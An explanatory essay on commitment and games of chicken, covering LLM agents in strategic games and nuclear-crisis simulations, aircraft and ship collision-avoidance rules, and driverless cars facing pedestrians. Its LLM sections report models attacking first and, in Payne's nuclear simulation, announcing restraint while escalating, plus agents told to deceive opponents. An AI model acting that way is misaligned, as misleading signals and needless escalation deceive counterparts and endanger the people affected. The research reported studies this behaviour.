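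Larger models may not alternate in this way, although size alone doesn't seem to make a model adapt. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters in a game where players contribute to a shared pot. People contribute less as the rounds go by, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. An agent that ignores its opponent's moves is effectively committed, even if nobody intended it to be.

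### Choosing a model to play

Choosing a language model to negotiate also means choosing how firm to be. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters in five games, including chicken. Each pair of models played 300 separate single rounds.

Models from the same family behaved very differently. In chicken, the version of Granite 4.1 with 8 billion parameters stood firm 96% of the time, while the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion never did. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 3-billion version had the highest score of the ten models, 87.5, and the 8-billion version had the lowest, 69.6.

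This fits the theory of commitment, because in a single round between strangers the other model has no evidence that its opponent always stands firm. The ranking also depends on who else is playing, and the firm model would have come first against nine models that always yielded.

Mammadli and colleagues then tested programs that choose a model for each round, aiming for a high score at a low running cost. In chicken, a program given the opposing model's identity scored 88.9, and one that learned only by trial and error scored 87.4, so identifying the opponent added little. A large language model that chose models by reasoning about past rounds scored 80.6.

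The models had information only about the current round, so none could build a reputation. If opponents could find out which model they would face, the owner's choice of model would become a visible commitment, and Granite, the firm model, might be worth sending after all.

### Attacking for safety

A model that tries to protect itself doesn't always yield. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini play a game in which each agent could attack or wait, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best if it attacked while the other waited, second best if both waited, third best if both attacked, and worst if it waited while the other attacked.

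That order makes each round a prisoner's dilemma, in which the cautious choice is to attack. GPT-5 explained one attack by writing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which is the security-level argument from the first section. In chicken the same argument leads to yielding, because the worst result comes from standing firm. An instruction to avoid the worst case could therefore make a system yield in one conflict and attack in another, and a system that mistakes one game for the other will choose the action that risks the worst case.

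Chupilkin ran 80 games in each of four conditions:

| Condition | Games that ended in an attack | One attacker | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length, no messages | 52 | 25 | 27 |
| The same, with public messages | 34 | 27 | 7 |
| The same, but known to last ten rounds | 80 | 28 | 52 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 65 | 14 | 51 |

A known final round made an attack certain. If both agents expect an attack in the last round, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning often appeared in the models' output.

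Letting the agents exchange messages greatly reduced mutual attacks but not one-sided ones. The agents could read each other's messages only from the second round onwards, and 33 of the 34 attacks in the messaging condition came in the first round. So most of the difference must come from how the agents behaved when they knew they would be able to talk.

Almost all games that continued past the first round stayed peaceful to the end, both with messages (46 of 47) and without (28 of 29). The agents usually kept their promises after the first round, then, but it is hard to attribute the peace to those promises. The choice of model made a bigger difference. Sonnet never attacked in either of these two conditions, whereas 96% of GPT-5's games across all four conditions ended in an attack.

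### Announcements in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested more directly whether models do what they say. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against itself. On every turn, each side forecast the other's move and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a player's action with a more severe one, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

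Signals matched actions about 70% of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini. Claude's signals were reliable mainly when little was at stake. At low levels of escalation, 84% of its actions matched its signals. At middle levels only 27% did, and 70% were more aggressive than announced. Its opponents could see this in their record of past turns, but they didn't adjust. Nothing bound Claude to its announcements, and its good record in minor matters made them more misleading when more was at stake.

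GPT-5.2 lost all four of its no-deadline games against the other models, even though it had the larger nuclear arsenal. Its opponents often rated it as highly likely to do what it said, and it said it would hold back. Payne concludes that they escalated because they trusted it not to respond. He also cites an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which a Gemini model exploited cooperative opponents and OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when doing so ruined them.

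GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. It became far more aggressive when holding back any longer would have meant certain defeat. In one of these games, it had repeatedly threatened stronger action than it took. On the final turn, it announced an expanded nuclear campaign and chose exactly that, and an accident then turned the campaign into all-out war. Gemini had noticed the earlier empty threats, so it ignored this accurate signal and predicted a conventional attack.

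Gemini's mistake would be easy to make with any rule inferred from behaviour, because a rule that looks like "always yield" may have an exception that nobody has seen yet. The record covered only what GPT-5.2 did while it still had time to recover, so it gave no evidence of what GPT-5.2 would do when it had no time left.

Firm moves seldom made the other side yield. After nuclear threats or strikes, opponents reduced their escalation only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The threats weren't binding and both sides moved at once, so no player faced an opponent that had visibly lost the ability to back down.

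When Claude played itself, the two sides used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one of them slowly lost territory. Each result comes from a single game, and the two games used different scenarios.

The tournament was also small. Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which may explain some of Gemini's remarks about using unpredictability as a tool.

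### Models that read each other's programs

A player that has to submit a program can show its rule instead of describing it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can understand such programs. They gave models 239 existing strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on programs that use random numbers.

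Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent could rewrite its program nine times, after seeing the opponent's previous version and the results. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) independently proposed using language models to interpret other agents' programs.

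The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid. All three types did best against the cooperative agents, so the cooperative agents were exploited somewhat, though Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe this as moderate. The cooperative agents often added defences against the methods in the opponent's previous program. After the first version, most programs relied less on reading the opponent's code during play and more on what the opponent had done.

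Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents could last. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

These cooperative agents fared better than GPT-5.2 did when it had no deadline, but they were playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent can defend itself against a defector by defecting too, raising its own payoff from 0 to 1. In chicken, with the usual payoffs, standing firm against a firm opponent lowers an agent's payoff from 1 to −9.

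## Published collision-avoidance rules for aircraft, ships and cars

The most important collision-avoidance rules are public, so pilots, ships' officers and the designers of driverless cars don't have to infer each other's rules from past behaviour. Anyone who wants to exploit the rules can also study them beforehand. An impatient driver has a reason to do this, though hardly anyone in the air does.

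### How two aircraft pick opposite directions

Airliners carry a device called TCAS II (Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System) as a last resort when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes how it works in its *ACAS Guide* (2025). The device sends signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders (radios) reply with data such as altitude. It then estimates the time to the closest approach by dividing the distance by the closing speed. If that time gets too short, the crew first hears a warning to look out for traffic and then, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, an instruction such as "Climb, climb". The crew should start to respond to the instruction within five seconds.

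If both aircraft climbed, the instructions would be useless, so the two devices make sure that they differ:

1. The device that detects the danger first chooses up or down, whichever suits the positions of the aircraft better.
2. It sends the other device a restriction, such as "do not pass above", and repeats it at least once a second.
3. The other device checks for a restriction before choosing, and picks the opposite direction.
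4. If both detect the danger at the same moment and choose the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

The address is a 24-bit number that identifies the aircraft. It is as arbitrary a tie-breaker as the rule that the animal facing the sun yields, but two computers can compare numbers without error. EUROCONTROL says the term "coordination" is slightly misleading because the devices do not negotiate. One transmits its choice and the other selects a compatible manoeuvre. The first is therefore a leader in the sense used earlier, but it gains no advantage, because climbing and descending are usually about equally acceptable to a crew. The encounter has the same worst outcome as chicken, a collision, but no reward for making the other side yield.

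The arrangement depends on both crews following their devices' advice. If one crew ignores it, the other aircraft can be less well protected than if the first had carried no such device, because the restriction sent by the first aircraft's device has already ruled out half of the other's options.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a cargo Boeing 757 and a passenger Tupolev 154 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the advice. According to the timeline by the German accident investigators, the BFU, someone in the Tupolev's cockpit pointed out that TCAS said "climb", and someone else replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev kept descending. Eight seconds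 before the collision, TCAS told its crew to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

Obeying the device and obeying the controller are both workable rules if everyone follows the same one. The controller didn't know the devices had given advice, so he couldn't tell that his instruction contradicted it. The international rules didn't settle which should come first. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators found them ambiguous and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

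TCAS might still have prevented the collision by reversing its advice, so that the Boeing climbed while the Tupolev descended. But the version then in use, 7.0, didn't reverse if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, and these two were descending together. A very similar encounter had occurred in Japan 17 months earlier, when one crew followed its device, the other followed the controller, and both descended. Violent last-moment manoeuvres saved the 677 people on the two aircraft, but 100 were injured. EUROCONTROL counts eight more such encounters in European airspace in the five years after Überlingen.

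Pilots must now follow the collision-avoidance device's advisories even if the controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew has reported that it is responding to an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path.

The software changed too, although more slowly. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which helped test the revised logic, dates the proposal to 2004. Version 7.1 detects when two aircraft are still converging because one crew isn't complying. It reverses the advice to the complying crew and gives the other crew advice that matches what it is already doing. It does this only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory, so that a slow crew has time to respond, and at least four seconds remain. Europe required version 7.1 on all larger civil aircraft from December 2015, more than 13 years after the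 collision.

The new version made each aircraft's commitment to its direction conditional on the other keeping to the opposite one, which protects a crew that follows the rules from one that doesn't.

### What ACAS X alters

ACAS X is a family of successors to TCAS II. Its designers replaced the hand-written rules for choosing an advisory with a large table of numbers. They calculated the table by dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes to find the best action at each point, and weighed the risk of a collision against the disruption of an unnecessary alert. In flight, the device estimates the probable positions and speeds of the aircraft about once a second and looks up the best advice, which is often to do nothing.

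A pilot could hardly predict this advice by reading the table. For coordination, only the announced direction and the other aircraft's response to it have to be predictable, and both have stayed simple. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, still announces its direction and uses the same tie-breaker as TCAS II, so the two systems can operate alongside each other.

In European simulations, ACAS Xa reduced the number of resolution advisories by about 60%. This could improve compliance, because more than two-thirds of European advisories come before the aircraft lose their required separation, and crews that get many apparently pointless alerts may be tempted to ignore the next one. With ACAS Xa, the simulated risk of collision was 3.7% to 4.2% of the risk without a collision-avoidance system, compared with 4.9% for TCAS II. The improvement was largest, about 47%, when one of the pilots didn't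 follow the advice. ACAS Xa did slightly worse than TCAS II between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system.

European rules have allowed ACAS Xa since March 2025. Other versions cover helicopters and drones, and can also advise drones to turn. TCAS II gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, where a descending aircraft could hit the ground. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* reports that the helicopter version consistently avoided the collision between an airliner and a helicopter in Washington when it was simulated.

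### Ships that stand on and ships that give way

Ships follow the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, each turns to starboard (its own right), and they pass port side to port side. Both turn, so neither wins or loses. The same instruction works for both because their right-hand sides face opposite ways, whereas two aircraft that both climbed would still collide. An officer who isn't sure whether a meeting is head-on must assume that it is.

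When two such vessels cross, the one that sees the other on its starboard side must give way and should avoid passing in front. It must act early and clearly enough for the other to notice. The other vessel, called the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed, because if it suddenly gave way too, it could turn into the path that the first vessel has chosen.

This duty changes as the ships get closer:

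- At first, the stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed.
- Once it becomes apparent that the other isn't taking proper action, it may manoeuvre to avoid a collision. If it can, it should not turn to port for a ship on its own port side, because the other may at last be turning to starboard.
- When the other vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone, it must take whatever action will help most.

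The stand-on vessel therefore plays "stand firm" with an exception for emergencies. A give-way vessel's captain who knows about the exception could refuse to give way and wait for the stand-on vessel to act. But the stand-on vessel only has to act when the two are dangerously close, and large ships turn and stop slowly. The captain who refused would risk the ship, and the blame for a collision, to avoid a short detour.

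The regulations apply to all vessels on the high seas, with no exemption for ships without a crew. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a separate safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July, according to IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)*. Sea and Job's *IMO adopts first global code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports that the code covers large cargo ships on international routes and will be voluntary for at least two years, after which the IMO intends to make it mandatory. Crew members, on board or ashore, must be able to override the autonomous system, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026). PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports that the master remains responsible for the ship even when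 ashore.

The collision regulations are hard to program because they call for "early" and "substantial" action but leave the distances to good seamanship. A programmer has to set numerical thresholds for when a stand-on vessel may act and when it must. A ship that always manoeuvres as soon as it is permitted to would be safer in any one encounter, but crews who learned this could stop giving way to it.

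The regulations also mostly cover encounters between two ships. When there are more, a vessel may have to hold its course for one ship and give way to another at the same time, and it can't do both.

### A safe distance for cars

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, tried to define a driver's duty of care mathematically (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give you, take care where you can't see, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

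The first rule requires a safe following distance. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as one can reasonably expect, while the car behind first speeds up during its response time and then brakes only moderately. The minimum gap is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's, or zero if that is negative:

*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + ρ*a*)² / 2*b*<sub>min</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / 2*b*<sub>max</sub>

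Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than *b*<sub>max</sub>.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). For illustration, let the response time be 1 second, the acceleration 2 m/s², the rear car's braking 4 m/s² and the front car's 8 m/s².

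- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second.
- It then needs 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.

The minimum gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, or about 2.8 seconds of driving. A car that responded in half a second and was guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² would need only 22 metres. The first car would need 81.5 metres if the car in front could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the response time and braking rates used in the rule, because these determine both how safe the rule is and whether traffic can flow.

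If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking by the end of its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. The proof that this works starts with the car at a safe gap. If the gap becomes unsafe, the car's response either restores a safe gap or brings the car to a stop, without a collision in either case, and the same argument then applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to check the result for cars travelling one behind another.

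The rule also avoids the difficulty ships have with several neighbours at once, because a car works out how hard it must brake for each neighbour and obeys the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this method would fail if a car also had to speed up for another approaching fast from behind, since the car in front might be braking. The ships' duty to hold course and speed creates the same kind of conflict.

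### Right of way and the guaranteed gap

A car with a green light must still stop, if it has room, for another car that has run a red light and is stuck in the junction. It must also stop, if it can do so in time, for a pedestrian who steps out against a red light. If it can't stop in time for the pedestrian, the pedestrian is responsible for the collision, and the car was entitled to approach at normal speed.

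This is Schelling's "last clear chance" written into a program. It also lets pedestrians predict when a car will stop for them. With the first set of values above, a car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) needs 29 metres to stop. Someone who steps out against the light 35 metres ahead can therefore count on it to stop in time, but someone who steps out 20 metres ahead can't. RSS thus requires a car to yield to everyone, but only when it is physically able to.

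Drivers can take advantage of the following distance in a similar way. Suppose a driverless car keeps its 56.5 metres on a busy road, and a driver in the next lane pulls into the gap, 25 metres in front of it. The manoeuvre breaks the rule against reckless cutting in, so any collision would be that driver's fault. But the driverless car must still avoid the collision if it can, so it drops back by 31.5 metres. This adds about 1.6 seconds to its journey, and the other driver gains a place in the lane. Cutting in front of a human driver would have been riskier, because a human might have closed the gap or might not have been paying attention. Once the driverless car has restored its 56.5 metres, the next driver can do the same.

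Blaming drivers for cutting in doesn't deter those who expect no collision. A fine might, as with running red lights, but RSS doesn't let the car deter them by refusing to make room if that would cause a crash. Quicker responses and better brakes would help by letting the car keep a shorter gap, since a 22-metre gap leaves much less space to cut into.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned that overly defensive driving would confuse people and block traffic, and they rejected the idea that a car should change lanes only if nobody else has to slow down. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as forbidding aggressive driving while permitting assertive driving. A car that follows RSS may therefore push in and make others slow down if they can brake comfortably, but it must never depend on anyone making an unreasonable effort.

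No standard requires the formula. The standard IEEE 2846, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model for automated driving must make about what other road users may reasonably do. IEEE has since added a guide to applying the assumptions and, in 2025, an amendment. Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* reports that the standard drew on RSS but is technology neutral, so manufacturers can use other models. A driver therefore can't tell from the standard how much room a particular car will leave, but could learn it by watching a few such cars.

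### Why the same openness works better in the air

The three sets of rules differ in how well they meet the conditions under which a shared rule prevents collisions.

| Condition | Aircraft | Ships | Cars using RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary roles | One goes up, the other down | Both turn right, or one gives way | The rear car keeps its distance, and the car without priority waits |
| Communication | Automatic, every second | Lights, sound signals and radio | Mostly movement, indicators and brake lights |
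| Tie-breaker | Transponder address | Doubtful meetings count as head-on | Priority of the road, and otherwise both may have to brake |
| Common obligation | Larger civil aircraft must carry the device, and crews must obey it | All vessels on the high seas | Everyone must obey traffic law, but only some cars follow RSS |
| Gain from cheating | Almost none | Some time and fuel | A few seconds, available many times a day |

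The last two conditions seem to matter most. Before the Überlingen collision, aircraft already had complementary roles, a data link and a tie-breaker, and these failed because the two crews followed different authorities. Cars could get better communication, but sending the message "I will brake" by radio would only make it safer for the other driver to cut in.

The proof that RSS prevents all collisions if everyone follows it therefore doesn't apply to roads shared with people, who sometimes cut in recklessly. On those roads, RSS guarantees only that the car won't cause an accident as long as others behave as RSS assumes.

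### What accident records can prove

A single collision can show how a rule can fail. Investigators traced the Überlingen collision to conflicting instructions from the air traffic controller and the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS), and to TCAS not reversing its instructions when one aircraft followed the controller instead. The near-collision in Japan showed that the problem wasn't isolated.

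A clean driving record is much weaker evidence of safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving. A car with the same rate would have a 37% chance of driving its first million hours without a fatal accident. They would like driverless cars to be a thousand times safer, and testing that on the road would take at least a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles. The test would have to be repeated after any change to the software.

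Mid-air collisions are rarer still, so analysts simulate them. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* used simulated close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Simulation lets analysts compare two devices in the same encounters, which accident records cannot do. It can also reveal harm caused by a device that reduces accidents overall. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, acknowledges in a booklet that TCAS will cause some near-collisions, although the total is less than a tenth of what it would be without the device. But such figures are reliable only if the assumptions about how aircraft meet and how pilots respond are accurate. For example, a model that assumed every pilot obeyed TCAS would exclude collisions like the one at Überlingen, where one crew did not.

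People's responses are an even bigger problem for cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator that predicts accidents accurately for one way of driving may fail for another, because other drivers will react differently. Data from real roads has the same limitation. If it was collected before people learned that a car always makes room, it can't show how they will behave afterwards.

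Accident records also leave out almost all exploitation. When a driver cuts in and the driverless car brakes in time, there is no accident, so the encounter looks like a success for the rule. Detecting exploitation would require measuring how often people cut in front of the car, how hard it brakes and how much time it loses, and comparing the results with those for human drivers on the same roads.

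## Driverless cars on public streets

A pedestrian can take advantage of a cautious car just by stepping into the road. Well before driverless taxis became common, several researchers predicted that people would learn this and slow the cars to a crawl. Enough driverless cars now use public streets to compare those predictions with what has happened.

### Crossing at will

At a crosswalk without traffic lights, a pedestrian and a driver both want to go first, and neither wants a collision. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) treats this as a game of chicken. Pedestrians usually wait, even where they have the right of way, because they have much more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. But they know that a driverless car will brake if it has room.

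Millard-Ball imagines city centres in 2050 where people cross wherever they like, cyclists ride in the middle of the lane and children play basketball in the street. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* compares the passengers' experience to driving down a street full of unsupervised five-year-olds. The cars might also cut in front of each other, since the other car could be relied on to brake. They would be so slow in dense areas that many people would walk or cycle instead. Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz that he hadn't tried stepping in front of a driverless car himself, because he always noticed them a bit too late.

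Not all of this would be exploitation, since a pedestrian with the right of way who makes a car stop is only exercising a legal right. Passengers lose time in both cases, but they have a real complaint only when someone makes the car yield when it has the right of way.

Stepping out also works only at certain distances. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) divides the road between a car and a pedestrian into three zones. If the car is very close, it can't stop in time. If it is far away, the pedestrian can get across before it arrives, even if it doesn't slow down. The trust zone lies between these two, where only the car can prevent a collision.

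Suppose the car is two metres wide, responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², and the pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second. At 18 km/h, the trust zone runs from about 4.3 to 7.1 metres in front of the car. At 36 km/h, it runs from about 12.1 to 14.3 metres, and above about 47 km/h it disappears. Most people want a wider margin of safety, so they also rely on cars to brake at greater distances. But on these assumptions, the streets where pedestrians can force a car to stop are mainly slow ones, such as those in Millard-Ball's city centres.

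### Why a perfectly safe car may never get through

A car that stops for one pedestrian loses a few seconds. If people keep arriving and each of them steps out, it may not move at all, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, analysed it with a version of chicken that unfolds over time:

1. Two players approach the point where their paths cross, along paths divided into squares.
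2. In every turn, both choose at the same moment whether to advance one square or two.
3. Each loses a little for every turn it takes to get through, and both lose much more if they collide.

The players can't swerve, signal or stop completely. When each can judge the other's intentions only by position, the best strategies for both include some chance of a collision. If two players at equal distances both slow down, their distances stay equal, so eventually one has to go ahead without knowing whether the other will give way. A car that never took this risk would have to give way to every pedestrian who knew about it.

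A game like this has several equilibria, and strangers at a junction have no shared history to help them choose one. Fox and colleagues start from an equal mixture of the reasonable equilibria and let each player adjust to the other until both settle on a strategy. Camara and Fox report that, with this method, the player who would suffer more in a crash yields more often. In the mixed equilibrium of ordinary chicken, that player yields less often, because each player's chance of standing firm depends on what the other has to lose. The prediction that pedestrians will mostly give way to a car that plays the game well may therefore depend on the method.

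In Camara, Cosar and colleagues' *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, 18 volunteers played the game on foot. They walked in pairs towards a crossing marked on a laboratory floor, and held up a card with a 1 or a 2 to show each move. Only 11% of their moves departed from the model's best strategy. That strategy fitted their behaviour only if a collision counted as no worse than losing two-thirds of a turn, presumably because bumping into a colleague does little harm. When the researchers switched to a simulated car in virtual reality, people accepted almost any delay to avoid a collision.

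If real pedestrians care that much about avoiding collisions, a tiny risk should deter them. But Camara and Fox consider even occasional deliberate collisions unethical, and point out that the law might treat a resulting death as murder.

They discuss milder penalties that a car could apply more often, such as sounding its horn, spraying water or driving uncomfortably close. If the car still lets the pedestrian cross, a penalty that lowers the pedestrian's utility by 2 has to be applied after more than half of such crossings to deter pedestrians. A penalty of less than 1 won't work even if the car applies it every time, because the pedestrian still gains by crossing.

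### Cars of two hidden types

Another way to create doubt is to mix cars that yield with cars that don't. Yoo and Slavkovik (2026), in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, consider a pedestrian who is about to cross illegally in front of a driverless car. Some cars give priority to people outside and stop for someone who steps out, while others give priority to their own passengers and don't stop. The pedestrian can't tell which type is coming, but knows that a share *p* of the cars will stop.

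Let *a* be the pedestrian's payoff from a collision, *e* the payoff from waiting and *c* the payoff from crossing first. Stepping out is worth *pc* + (1 − *p*)*a* on average. This is at least as good as waiting if

*p* ≥ (*e* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*)

With payoffs of −10, 0 and 1, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Below it, the pedestrian waits and both types of car drive on in the only equilibrium. Above it, there is also an equilibrium in which the pedestrian steps out. If 95% of cars yield, stepping out is worth 0.45 on average, even though one crossing in 20 ends in a collision. With a collision payoff of −10,000, the threshold rises to about 99.99%, so one firm car in 10,000 would be enough to keep pedestrians on the pavement.

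Waiting remains an equilibrium above the threshold because the car and the pedestrian choose at the same time in the model. A car has no reason to stop if the pedestrian is going to wait. On a real street, the pedestrian can step out while the car still has time to brake. Yielding cars then stop, so a pedestrian who knows that the share of yielding cars is above the threshold does better by stepping out.

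According to Yoo and Slavkovik's inequality, yielding cars encourage pedestrians to cross and firm cars deter them. A worse collision raises the threshold because pedestrians then need a larger share of yielding cars before crossing is worth the risk. Their account of this result doesn't always match the inequality. They write that keeping a certain proportion of yielding cars prevents pedestrians from exploiting them, and that the worse a collision is, the more yielding cars it takes to deter risky crossing.

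In another passage, Yoo and Slavkovik do attribute the deterrence to the firm cars. But they also advise policymakers to keep the share of yielding cars just below 1. A share of 95% would follow that advice, yet with the payoffs above, pedestrians would still gain by stepping out. To deter them, the share must be below (*e* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*).

The deterrent also depends on the strange assumption that hitting a pedestrian is better for the firm cars than stopping. In Yoo and Slavkovik's example, these cars get −0.1 for a collision and −0.2 for stopping. They justify this by saying that the delay matters more than the risk of a minor collision. They add in a footnote that the model is about dilemmas in which a collision is unavoidable, but in the model a car can avoid the collision by stopping, which lets the pedestrian cross unharmed.

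Protecting passengers doesn't normally require hitting anyone, and a collision can hurt passengers too. If stopping scored better than a collision for the firm cars, they would stop for anyone who stepped out, as the yielding cars do, and would no longer deter people from doing so. The assumption that stopping scores no better makes more sense when stopping itself endangers the passengers, as in a carjacking, an example Yoo and Slavkovik mention.

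Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016) that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of others. They wanted other people to buy these cars but preferred cars that protected passengers for themselves. If everyone bought the car they preferred, everyone would be in more danger when on foot. However, these surveys were about who should die in an unavoidable accident, which comes up much less often than who should wait. They don't show that buyers want a car that would hit someone to save time.

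The company that runs a driverless taxi fleet sets one rule for all its cars, so passengers don't choose it. Anyone can recognise one of these cars, and because they all follow the same rule, a few encounters may be enough to learn how the rest behave.

### Watching people around automated shuttles

Surveys have produced conflicting results on how pedestrians will behave around these vehicles. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, described earlier, found that pedestrians mostly expected to be more careful around them. Zhao and colleagues (2022) surveyed 493 people in Australia and found that they were more inclined to make a risky crossing in front of an automated vehicle than in front of a human-driven one, according to a summary in *Wait or cross?* (2026).

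Camara and Fox cite a video study of automated shuttles as evidence that pedestrians may take advantage of them, but the study offers little support for this. In *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019) analysed 22 hours of video from the French city of La Rochelle and the Greek city of Trikala. They identified only five cases of people testing a shuttle among 516 observations. In two of them, middle-aged men jumped out to see whether it would stop, and in another a teenage girl stuck out her leg. People tended to keep their distance where there was room. In Trikala, some stopped at zebra crossings to let the shuttle pass, although they should have had priority.

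De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022), in *Interact or counteract?*, tested the game-theoretic prediction more directly. They filmed two shuttles at five places along a 1.2-kilometre route in Oslo, at intervals between May and October 2019. If people were learning to exploit the shuttles, they would have gone first more and more often. In weeks of video, the researchers counted 21 cases of aggressive or inconsiderate behaviour, too few to reveal a trend, and found very little sign of change in other interactions. In shared areas, pedestrians who met a shuttle head-on moved out of its way more than 90% of the time.

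The shuttles were less cautious than the theory assumes. They failed to give way to pedestrians in 26% of encounters at one crossing and 50% at another, and they cut in front of cyclists in 23 of 61 right turns. De Ceunynck and colleagues conclude that people couldn't learn to rely on a yielding rule that the shuttles didn't follow. The study therefore doesn't refute Millard-Ball's prediction, which depends on vehicles yielding reliably. The shuttle operator reported one cyclist who for some time rode close to a shuttle almost every day and forced it to stop, but this happened outside the filming periods.

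De Ceunynck and colleagues also doubt that chicken is the right model for most traffic. They prefer the leader game, in which going second is better than both waiting. A pedestrian who is sure that the car will stop does best by going first in either game, so Millard-Ball's prediction doesn't change. But the leader game better explains why excessive caution is a nuisance even when nobody exploits it. Pokorny and colleagues, who filmed the same kind of shuttle in Oslo a year later, several times saw a shuttle and a cyclist each stop for the other. They also reported that some people misused the shuttles' defensive driving.

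Driverless taxis don't always stop at crossings either. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, recorded more than a dozen Waymo taxis driving past him at a marked crossing in San Francisco during one week in 2024. In his video, Fowler took one step off the kerb and then paused to see what the taxis would do.

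Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* reports Waymo's explanation that its cars look for signs that someone intends to cross, such as forward movement, and may not stop if the cars beside them don't. Fowler replied that California law requires them to stop. Under such a rule, a pedestrian who keeps walking does better than one who waits to see what happens, so the rule rewards the boldness that the theory predicts. Waymo also tries to reassure hesitant pedestrians with symbols on the car's roof dome that show when it is yielding to them (Waymo, 2024).

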